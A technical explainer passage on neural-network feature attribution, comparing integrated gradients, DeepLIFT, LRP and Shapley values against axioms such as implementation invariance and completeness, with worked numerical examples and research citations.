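Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same numbers. Taxes equal 0.4 times income at every point on the straight line from the baseline, so the two models have equal scores along that line. Their partial derivatives differ because each one measures the effect of changing income while taxes stay fixed, which never happens to a real applicant.

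Anders and colleagues also proved a general version. Real data usually lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions (d) than the input space (D). Two models with the same outputs on this surface must have the same slopes along it, but their slopes in other directions can be almost anything. For any classifier and any target heatmap, there is another classifier that has the same outputs on the data and a gradient map that, after rescaling, matches the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D. They proved similar results for gradient times input and for one version of LRP.

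They then trained altered image classifiers whose heatmaps showed the number 42, whatever the picture. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and a single altered network produced the false heatmaps under gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the original and altered networks are not functionally equivalent. But it means an auditor can't rely on the axiom to catch a manipulated model whose outputs look normal on every test case.

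One remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the data surface. In the loan example, this gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both models. For photographs, someone first has to estimate the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, found the same weakness in Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the output over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input values. They trained a biased income classifier, then retrained it to hide its use of sex on unrealistic inputs. The two classifiers made the same prediction for over 99% of test cases, but the importance of sex fell sharply in the standard Shapley values. It still fell by more than half in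 variants that fill in missing features with realistic values instead of baseline ones.

However, those realistic versions can credit a feature that the model ignores if it is correlated with one that the model uses. Yeh and colleagues' solution multiplies the model's output by an estimate of how common each input is. This did much better in their test, but the attributions then explain that product rather than the model's output.

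Nearly equal outputs are not enough either. Compare x₁ + x₂ with

x₁ + x₂ + 0.001 × sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)).

The two functions never differ by more than 0.001. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients give (1, 1) for the plain sum and (11, −9) for the function with the ripple. The ripple is tiny but steep, and the path runs along the line where it is steepest. A trained network is unlikely to contain such an extreme ripple, but the example shows that the axiom does not constrain the attributions of a compressed network if its outputs differ from the original's by even a rounding error.

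Whether two classifiers are equivalent also depends on which output we call F. The softmax uses only the differences between logits, so adding the same function to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a two-class network has logits x and 0, adding 5x to both gives 6x and 5x. The gradient of the first logit rises from 1 to 6, but the predictions don't change. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concluded that the gradient of a single logit may reveal little about how a network distinguishes between classes. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same problem in class activation maps, another kind of heatmap, which can be brightened or dimmed arbitrarily by such a shift.

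The two networks are equivalent if F is a probability but not if it is a logit. Sundararajan and colleagues give F a range of 0 to 1, which suits probabilities, but Anders and colleagues note that people usually compute explanations from the logits, before the softmax.

### Shifting the data

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a further requirement called input invariance. Suppose we add a constant m to every input and change the biases in the first layer from b to b − w·m. The hidden units then receive the same numbers as before, and so do all the layers above them. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should stay the same too.

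Implementation invariance doesn't require this, because the original and adjusted networks give different outputs when they receive the same numbers. They give equal outputs only when each receives the picture in its own encoding. Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in one encoding and from −1 to 0 in the other. A one-pixel version, with F(x) = 3x and a pixel of brightness 0.8, shows what happens:

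| | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Pixels from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Network | 3x | 3x + 3 |
| Output | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2.4 | 2.4 |

On the digits, gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same heatmaps in both encodings, while gradient times input and LRP gave different ones. Integrated gradients gave matching heatmaps with a black baseline but not with a baseline of zero.

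In the second encoding zero means white, so the −0.6 correctly measures how the output changes when the pixel goes from white to its actual brightness. The mistake is to treat zero as the same baseline in both encodings.

A black baseline doesn't always work, however. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to the data instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with both baselines, and the pattern appeared in the heatmap. Their black baseline was a uniform image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. After the pattern is added, a uniform image no longer corresponds to the same original image.

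Adding the pattern to the baseline as well fixes this. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) discusses a condition called affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when the input, baseline and model are converted together. It covers shifts and changes of unit, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated gradients satisfy this condition, so the failures that Kindermans and colleagues found come from leaving the baseline unchanged. This mistake is easy to make because software often uses a baseline of zero by default and few users think about what zero means after preprocessing.

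### Where the derivative does not exist

The argument that equivalent networks have equal gradients assumes that the gradients exist. A ReLU has no gradient at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Software usually returns 0 there by convention, which can make integrated gradients depend on the implementation.

The larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), can be written with a ReLU in two ways:

- Network A: x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
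- Network B: x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The networks are functionally equivalent. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). At every point on the straight line between them, x₁ equals x₂, so the ReLU receives exactly 0 and the software uses a slope of 0. In network A, the derivative is therefore 0 for x₁ and 1 − 0 = 1 for x₂. In network B, it is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Both features change by 1, so the computed integrated gradients are (0, 1) for network A and (1, 0) for network B.

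Checking completeness doesn't help, because both pairs add up to the correct total of 1. If the software used a slope of s at the kink, the attributions would be (s, 1 − s) and (1 − s, s), which are equal only when s = ½.

Strictly speaking, this does not violate the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the same function, input and baseline as an example in which integrated gradients do not exist, because the partial derivatives are undefined at every point on the path. The function meets the usual condition of being differentiable almost everywhere, since its kinks form only a line in the plane, but the path runs along that line.

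Moving the baseline to (0, 0.1) solves the problem, since both networks then give (0, 0.9). Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation with a slope of ½ at 0, also works. Both networks then give (½, ½), however closely the softplus follows the ReLU.

Exact ties like this one can occur in real images. Two pixels with the same value stay equal along the line from a black baseline, so ties can arise in a network that takes the maximum over a patch of uniform colour. The convention also matters more widely than the theory suggests. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, found that at ordinary 32-bit precision, changing the slope assigned to ReLU at 0 considerably altered the results of backpropagation in about half of cases. They were studying training, though, and integrated gradients average over many points, which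 should reduce the effect unless the ties persist along the path.

### When the implementation is the point

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the algorithm a network uses to compute its output, and for researchers with this aim, two equivalent networks may deserve different explanations. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

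They also built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that gave identical outputs at the moment of response. Trials that only set the input and read the output could not distinguish the networks, however many were run. Recording one internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The usual reply is that a heatmap over the pixels is meant to show which inputs the output depends on, and that what the hidden units do in between is a different question. Lundstrom and colleagues accept that someone could define attribution to include the implementation, but choose not to. The axiom is then part of how they define the problem, and a researcher with a different problem has no reason to adopt it.

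That reply seems right, but it doesn't justify the methods that break the axiom. If a method gives two equivalent networks different heatmaps, the difference must come from the implementation, but it may not help us understand how either network works. For instance, we can't tell from the credit guided backpropagation gives x₁ in the example above that the two ReLU routes cancel. Someone who wants to understand the mechanism would do better to change the hidden units directly and see what happens.

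Even that may not produce a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one explanation.

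These were tiny networks, and evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but are interchangeable, which would make the choice between them fairly harmless. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst could reasonably make and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Some of the variety is trivial, because adding a variable with no effect on the output produces a new circuit that is just as faithful, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

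Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. More modest claims can also hold without a unique circuit. For example, "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer" can be true even if several such sets exist. By intervening on the models' components, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters.

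## Why DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation depend on implementation

DeepLIFT and LRP divide credit at every hidden unit. Equivalent networks can have different hidden units, so either method can give them different attributions. In DeepLIFT, these differences come from how it measures slopes, and in LRP they come mostly from the biases.

### The Rescale rule

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the baseline and once on the input, and records the value of every unit both times. A unit's value on the baseline is its reference activation. Let Δ stand for the change in any quantity from the baseline run to the input run. DeepLIFT then works backwards from the output, and gives each step a multiplier that does the job of a slope in backpropagation:

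1. Where a unit takes a weighted sum, the multiplier for each incoming number is its weight. The bias is the same in both runs, so it drops out of Δ.
2. Where a unit applies a nonlinear function, the multiplier is Δoutput / Δinput. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule.
3. The multipliers along a route from a feature to the output multiply together, and the products for separate routes add up.
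4. The attribution of feature i is Δxᵢ times its total multiplier.

Step 3 is the chain rule with finite ratios in place of derivatives. If m(a → b) is the multiplier from a to b, and the hidden units y₁, y₂, … lie between feature xᵢ and output z, then

m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → z).

A network can compute min(1, x) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from the baseline 0 to the input 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its DeepLIFT multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the total multiplier is (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. DeepLIFT therefore attributes 2 × ½ = 1 to x, which is the whole rise in the output, whereas the gradient gave 0.

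The rule also corrects the opposite error, attributing too much to an input. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.001, the multiplier is 0.001/10.001, so x gets 0.001, the amount by which the output rose, whereas gradient times input gave it 10.001.

If a unit's input hardly changes between the two runs, the ratio's denominator is close to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest using the derivative instead, since the ratio approaches it as the change shrinks.

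In DeepLIFT, a ReLU's multiplier is 1 if the unit is on for both the baseline and the input, and 0 if it is off for both, the same as its derivative. The multiplier falls between 0 and 1 only when the ReLU switches on or off between the baseline and the input, so in a ReLU network DeepLIFT differs from ordinary backpropagation only at those units.

Ancona and colleagues proved that a feature's DeepLIFT attribution under the Rescale rule equals the feature's change multiplied by a modified partial derivative, in which Δoutput / Δinput replaces the derivative of every nonlinear function. A programmer can therefore implement DeepLIFT in standard software by overriding those derivatives with a few lines of code.

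### Why finite slopes do not chain

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the problem with a one-line formula. If a number u feeds a hidden value h, which feeds an output y, they say that in general

Δy/Δu ≠ (Δy/Δh) × (Δh/Δu).

Read literally, this is wrong, because the two copies of Δh cancel and the two sides are equal whenever Δh isn't zero. A single chain of one-input steps gives the right answer however many steps it has, as min(1, x) did above. More generally, if a function has only one feature, DeepLIFT gives the same attribution for every implementation built from weighted sums and one-input nonlinear functions. Its attributions add up to the change in the output, so the only feature must get all of it.

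The formula makes sense only when at least two inputs change. The ratio Δy/Δx₁ then no longer measures the effect of x₁, because x₂ has changed too. A partial derivative holds x₂ fixed and has one value, which backpropagation computes whatever the hidden units are. Finite slopes have no such value, so methods that use them must divide one total change among several features, and the division depends on where in the network those features are combined.

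### The counterexample from 2017

The functionally equivalent networks f and g from the previous section show this happening:

- f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), where both outputs are 1. The two runs give:

| Unit | Its input, baseline → input | Its output, baseline → input | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
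| f: ReLU(x₁) | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 1 |
| f: ReLU(x₂) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| f: outer ReLU | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | ½ |
| g: ReLU(x₁ − 1) | −1 → 2 | 0 → 2 | ⅔ |
| g: ReLU(x₂) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| g: outer ReLU | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |

For f, x₁ gets 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ gets 1 × 1 × (−1) × ½ = −0.5. For g, x₁ gets 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 and x₂ gets 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1. Both pairs add up to 1, so checking the total does not reveal the problem.

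The difference lies in which feature pays for the threshold. In both networks, x₁ pushes the output up by 3, x₂ pushes it down by 1, and the constant −1 uses up one unit of the rise. Network f combines the two features first and applies the threshold to the result. The outer ReLU therefore passes on only half of the combined change, and the Rescale rule halves both contributions. Network g applies the threshold to x₁ before x₂ comes in, so x₁ bears the entire loss and x₂ keeps its full −1. (Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.)

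Raising the threshold in both networks from 1 to 100 keeps them equivalent but makes the gap between their attributions much wider. For the input (101, 0.5), DeepLIFT gives roughly (0.502, −0.002) for f and (1, −0.5) for g. So x₂ appears to hardly matter in f but to cancel half of x₁'s contribution in g.

Such disagreements occur only under certain conditions. If we go back to a threshold of 1 and move the baseline to (2, 0.5), every ReLU is on in both runs, all the multipliers are 1, and both networks give (1, −0.5). Disagreements also occur only when the networks have nonlinear functions in more than one layer. With a single hidden layer, each unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline, so the unit's finite slope equals its average derivative along the line. DeepLIFT then equals integrated gradients and can't depend on the implementation.

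This also explains why DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation happen to give the same attributions as integrated gradients for f. The inner ReLUs of f are active all the way from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so only the outer ReLU changes slope along the path. In g, the inner ReLU(x₁ − 1) changes slope as well.

### LRP and the bias

LRP passes back the output score itself rather than a change from a baseline. Suppose unit j has received relevance Rⱼ, its share of the score. Each unit i in the layer below contributed zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to the weighted sum of unit j, where xᵢ is the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The basic rule sends back a proportional part:

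relevance sent from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

A unit that feeds several units sums the relevance it receives from them. In practice, the rule adds a small stabiliser, ε, to the denominator to keep the ratio from becoming too large when zⱼ is close to zero.

The rule leaves open whether zⱼ includes the bias. Bach and colleagues include it in their original paper, so the bias bⱼ receives a share of the relevance and the inputs together receive Rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). They add that the bias's share can go back to the inputs if necessary. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) sums only the weighted inputs in the denominator, so the inputs always receive all of Rⱼ.

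Whether LRP passes the test depends on how it treats the biases. Sundararajan and colleagues report the same numbers for LRP as for DeepLIFT, (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, citing the version of LRP by Binder and colleagues. These numbers follow if we leave out the biases. In f, the outer unit receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which add up to 2, so the output score of 1 divides into 3/2 and −1/2. In g, it receives 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so the shares are 2 and −1. The inner units have only one input each, so they pass their whole share back to it.

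If the biases take their share, the denominator in f is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the features get 3/1 = 3 and −1/1 = −1. The bias gets the remaining −1. In g, the inner unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) first receives 2. Its own sum is 3 − 1 = 2, so it sends x₁ 3/2 of that relevance, which is 3, and its bias takes −1. Both networks now give (3, −1). Sending the share of each bias back to the inputs of its unit in equal parts yields a third set of answers:

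| Treatment of the bias in LRP | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Keeps its share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Share split equally among the unit's inputs | (2.5, −1.5) | (2, −1) |

The claim that LRP breaks implementation invariance is therefore true of some versions and not of others, at least for this pair.

When layer-wise relevance propagation leaves out the bias, its attributions can depend on the implementation even if the function is linear. Consider x₁ + x₂ − 1 at (3, 1), where the output is 3. If a single unit computes the function, the weighted inputs are 3 and 1, so x₁ and x₂ get 2.25 and 0.75. If an earlier unit subtracts the 1 from x₁ before the sum, the inputs to the last unit are 2 and 1, so x₁ and x₂ get 2 and 1. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for both implementations because constants drop out of every Δ.

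This case arises whenever a batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean before the next layer sums its inputs. Fusing the two layers moves the constant from the subtraction to the sum. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to fuse the normalisation layer with a neighbouring layer, whether the network normalises before or after the activation function. Fusing is useful because it gives every user the same convention, but the heatmap still depends on that convention.

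### The invariant version loses sensitivity

The version in which biases keep their share gives the same answer for f and g because, in a ReLU network, it is gradient times input in disguise. Shrikumar and colleagues showed this in their 2016 preprint. Follow the relevance from unit k through unit j to unit i. If the bias is in the denominator, the denominator for an active ReLU is simply the unit's own value. Starting with the output unit k, whose relevance equals its value xₖ, we get

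(xᵢwᵢⱼ / xⱼ) × (xⱼwⱼₖ / xₖ) × xₖ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼ × wⱼₖ.

The hidden values xⱼ and xₖ cancel, leaving the value of unit i times the product of the weights. When the ReLUs are on, that product is the slope along that route. A ReLU that is off has a value of zero, so it receives no relevance, just as it blocks the gradient.

Ancona and colleagues reached the same result more generally. They showed that this form of LRP uses the ratio of a nonlinear function's output to its input where backpropagation uses the derivative. For a ReLU, the ratio equals the derivative, which is 1 or 0. Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence only for ReLU networks without biases. That is the safer statement for a reader who doesn't know which convention a program follows, because the conventions give the same result when there are no biases.

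Gradient times input is implementation invariant but fails Sensitivity(a), so the same is true of LRP with biases. For example, in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0 and the entire score comes from the constant 1. LRP with biases therefore assigns all the relevance to the bias and none to x, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Leaving out the bias doesn't fix the attribution for this network either. The only weighted input to the output unit is 0, so the share is 0/0, which the stabiliser turns into 0, and x gets 0. The same function can also be written as x − ReLU(x − 1). In that network the weighted inputs at x = 2 are 2 and −1, both shares go to x, and x gets 1. LRP without biases can therefore give different attributions for the same function, even when it has only one feature, which DeepLIFT never does for networks of this kind. Sundararajan and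 colleagues say that LRP avoids the sensitivity problem by using a baseline, but this overstates what either version of LRP does.

The invariance of the other version doesn't extend beyond ReLU networks. The sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, satisfies

sigmoid(x) = ½ + ½ tanh(x/2).

At x = 2, both sides equal 0.881. If the network is a single sigmoid unit with no bias, LRP assigns all 0.881 to x. If it is a tanh unit followed by a weight of ½ and a bias of ½, LRP assigns 0.5 to the bias and 0.381 to x. The second answer is better here because it equals the increase in output from x = 0 to x = 2.

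Sigmoid units cause another problem in LRP. They output ½ when their input is 0, so the ratio of output to input grows without limit as the input approaches 0, and is about 50 at an input of 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid units. They suspected that the cause was these large ratios, which concentrate the relevance on a few features.

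Binder and colleagues also describe a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. When its parameter β is 0, only positive contributions receive relevance. For the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) at (1, 1), the positive contributions are 1 from x₂ and 1 from the first ReLU, so each feature gets a relevance of ½. In an equivalent network that computes x₂ directly, x₁ gets no relevance. The rule breaks implementation invariance in much the same way as guided backpropagation, because it counts only one of two paths that cancel.

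### Products in transformers

The networks discussed so far multiply numbers only by fixed weights. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. An attention layer multiplies query vectors by key vectors to get raw scores, then multiplies value vectors by the attention weights computed from those scores. LRP therefore needs a rule for dividing relevance between the two factors of such a product.

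AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits it equally. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, proved that this rule breaks implementation invariance. Their example is the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A computer multiplies two numbers at a time, so it has to choose an order:

| Order of multiplication | First split | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
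|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 12 to x₁x₂, 12 to x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 to x₁, 12 to x₂x₃ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The feature that is multiplied in last gets twice as much as each of the others, so repeated halving can't give all three features an equal share of 8 in any order. Leave-one-out doesn't depend on the order, since setting any one feature to zero makes the product zero. But it gives each feature 24, which adds up to three times the output.

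DeepLIFT has the same problem under the product rule from the 2016 preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues. That rule sets each factor's multiplier to the average of the other factor's values in the two runs. In the first order, with a baseline of zero, x₃ has a multiplier of ½ × 6 = 3 and an attribution of 4 × 3 = 12. The same method applied to the remaining features reproduces both rows of the table.

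In linear attention, a variant that omits the softmax, a program can multiply the matrices of queries, keys and values (Q, K and V) as either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) and get the same output. In a study by You and colleagues, small networks built both ways for handwritten digits produced different attributions. Standard attention applies the softmax between the two multiplications, so a program can't regroup them. The researchers suggest that standard attention may also violate implementation invariance, but their example doesn't prove it.

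An older approach, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. This removes the equal split, but the result then depends on which factor the network's designer called a weight. For the product x₁x₂, x₂ gets all the credit if x₁ is treated as the weight, and x₁ gets it if the roles are reversed.

Software for DeepLIFT involves the same choice. According to the documentation of *DeepLIFT*, the package from the developers' laboratory (kundajelab), one group that tested DeepLIFT on language tasks treated gates (units whose values multiply other units) as weights, while the DeepSHAP package assigns credit to them. A third package, DeepExplain, uses the ordinary derivative for products and so loses completeness.

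### The defence of DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT's developers accept this criticism in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018). They write that the method uses knowledge of the network's internal structure and could therefore give "slightly different results for functionally equivalent networks", so it may not always be the better choice. They defend it because it is fast, agrees closely with integrated gradients in practice, and has a second rule for cases where they consider integrated gradients misleading.

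DeepLIFT needs a single backward pass once the network has run on the input and the baseline, while integrated gradients need a gradient at many points along the line between the two. When Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje scored the hidden units of a digit classifier, DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds. A version of integrated gradients for hidden units took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100. The researchers say that better batching would have sped up integrated gradients, so these times exaggerate the difference between the methods. The difference in speed still matters in genomics, where their laboratory averages the attributions over a collection of baselines.

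Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients, except in networks that multiply features together. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje got a similar result when they reset the most changed hidden units to their reference activations and checked how well the attributions predicted the change in the output. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.1 for the Rescale rule, 255.5 for integrated gradients, and 255.3 for the gradient times the change from the baseline. Because the test barely distinguished the three methods, it is weak evidence that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients would agree in a network where saturation mattered.

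The answers are usually only "slightly different", but the method doesn't guarantee this, as the pair of networks with a threshold of 100 shows. A user who studies only one fixed network will never see two conflicting answers, but still has no reason to prefer the one that network's construction gives.

Shrikumar and colleagues did remove two related dependences from DeepLIFT. One arises because the same function can be added to every logit without changing the predictions. They subtract the average contribution across all classes, which cancels anything the logits have in common. With logits x and 0, the contribution of x to the first class becomes half the change in x, and it is the same with logits 6x and 5x.

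The other correction applies to DNA, where four numbers encode each letter, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Adding 5 to all four weights at a position and subtracting 5 from the bias doesn't change the output for a real sequence, but with a baseline of zeros, it raises the contribution of whichever letter is present by 5. The 2016 preprint recommends shifting the weights so that their average at each position is zero, which gives both versions of the network the same weights.

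The second rule, RevealCancel, came with the 2017 paper. Its test case is min(i₁, i₂), built as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The ReLU's input and output both rise by 2, so its multiplier under the Rescale rule is 1. The Rescale rule therefore attributes 3 − 3 = 0 to i₁ and 1 to i₂. Gradients and integrated gradients also attribute everything to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading, because the output would also be 0 if i₁ were 0.

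RevealCancel separates the positive and negative changes arriving at a unit. It measures the effect of the positive part twice, once before adding the negative part and once after, and takes the average. It then does the same for the negative part. In the example, the positive part is +3 and the negative part is −1:

- Effect of +3: ½ × [ReLU(3) − ReLU(0)] + ½ × [ReLU(2) − ReLU(−1)] = ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5
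- Effect of −1: ½ × [ReLU(−1) − ReLU(0)] + ½ × [ReLU(2) − ReLU(3)] = 0 − ½ = −0.5

The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so i₁ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and i₂ gets 0.5. Averaging over the two orders applies the idea behind Shapley values to two groups of changes at one unit instead of to all the features at once.

RevealCancel also happens to resolve the 2017 counterexample, giving (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1). But it isn't implementation invariant in general. If the baseline is (0, 3) instead, the fall in x₂ helps to raise the output, so both features push the outer unit in the same direction. With no negative part to separate, the rule divides the credit in proportion to the features' contributions, as Rescale does. In f, the features raise the outer unit's sum by 3 and 2, so they get 0.6 and 0.4. In g, the threshold has already reduced the contribution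 of x₁ to 2, so they get 0.5 each.

The developers don't recommend RevealCancel everywhere. If a unit's input stays below its threshold and its small changes are only noise, the Rescale rule gives those changes no credit, but RevealCancel may give them some. Version 0.6.6 of the package therefore defaulted to the Rescale rule for convolutional layers and RevealCancel for fully connected ones.

This default creates a new dependence on implementation. A convolution is a weighted sum in which many of the weights are zero and the others repeat, so an engineer can rewrite it as a fully connected layer without changing any output. The software would then apply a different rule to the same computation. The choice of package can also change the attributions, because DeepSHAP and DeepExplain offer only the Rescale rule. For min(i₁, i₂) at (3, 1), they credit i₂ alone, while the original package can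 split the credit equally.

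## Completeness: attributions that sum to the change in output

The DeepLIFT packages split the credit for min(i₁, i₂) in different ways, but in each case the attributions at (3, 1) add up to 1, the rise in the output from the baseline (0, 0). Completeness makes this a general requirement. A method satisfies the axiom if, for every function F, every input x and every baseline x',

> a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x').

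The axiom fixes the total and leaves the division among the features open, so (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) both pass.

### Summation-to-delta, efficiency and conservation

Game theorists call the property efficiency, because the players' shares must add up to the whole payoff. Shrikumar and colleagues call DeepLIFT's version summation-to-delta, where delta is the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. Although Ancona and colleagues treat completeness, efficiency and summation-to-delta as one property, summation-to-delta also covers hidden units. If a set of hidden units is enough to compute the output, their contributions must add up to delta. In the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) at (3, 1), the two inner ReLUs contribute 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1, as do the attributions of the inputs.

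LRP has a different rule, called conservation. Bach and colleagues require the relevance in every layer to add up to the output F(x), without subtracting the output at a baseline. For the linear model 5 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ at (4, 1), conservation requires a total of 10, while completeness with a baseline of (0, 0) requires 5. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) defines completeness to cover both cases. A method must account for the difference in outputs if it uses a reference input, and for the whole output if it doesn't.

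The version without a baseline conflicts with Sensitivity(b), as Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. Suppose F always equals 5. No feature affects the output, so Sensitivity(b) requires every attribution to be 0, but the attributions must also add up to 5. LRP can't satisfy both requirements. If it assigns the 5 to the bias, the feature attributions don't add up to the output. If it divides the 5 among the features, it violates Sensitivity(b).

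A bias can also push the total above the output. If the biases keep their share of the relevance in the ReLU network above, the features get 3 and −1, which add up to twice the output. The stabiliser ε also absorbs relevance. If a unit has no bias and its weighted sum is 1, then with ε = 0.25 its inputs receive only 1/1.25, or 80%, of its relevance. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all of it.

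Sarpong and Commey write that LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all satisfy completeness in the same form, but LRP does so only under certain conditions. Ancona and colleagues give a sufficient set: the network has no biases, its nonlinear functions output 0 when their input is 0, and the baseline is zero. The output at the baseline is then 0, so conservation and completeness require the same total, which LRP's attributions match except for the small amount the stabiliser absorbs.

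An attribution can satisfy conservation exactly and still not be sensible. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. In the linear model, the terms are 8 and −3, so x₁ gets 8/11 of 10, or 7.27, and x₂ gets 2.73. These attributions sum to the output, but x₂'s is positive even though its term lowers the output.

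### Why the total matters

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They think it is clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features. Suppose such a model estimates a premium of $900 for an applicant and $600 for the baseline. A complete method might attribute $250 to missed payments, $90 to a short credit history and −$40 to low debt, which add up to the $300 difference. If the attributions added up to only $170, the applicant couldn't tell where the other $130 came from.

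The total matters less to someone who only wants to know which pixels led a classifier to its top label. Doubling every attribution would not change the ranking of the pixels, and the heatmap would look the same after the usual rescaling of its colours.

Completeness also lets us read attributions as percentages of the score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, using features of single atoms and of pairs of atoms. In one molecule, pairs joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. Because the method is complete, we can subtract to find that single atoms contributed the remaining 57%.

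Completeness also lets anyone check the total. Running the model on the input x and the baseline x' gives F(x) − F(x'), and if the attributions don't sum to this difference, the calculation contains an error. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check for integrated gradients because software can only approximate them.

### Too little credit and too much

Leave-one-out and gradient times input can miss the correct total in both directions. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), they give:

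| Function | Rise in output | Leave-one-out | Gradient times input | Total for either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, i₁ + i₂) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

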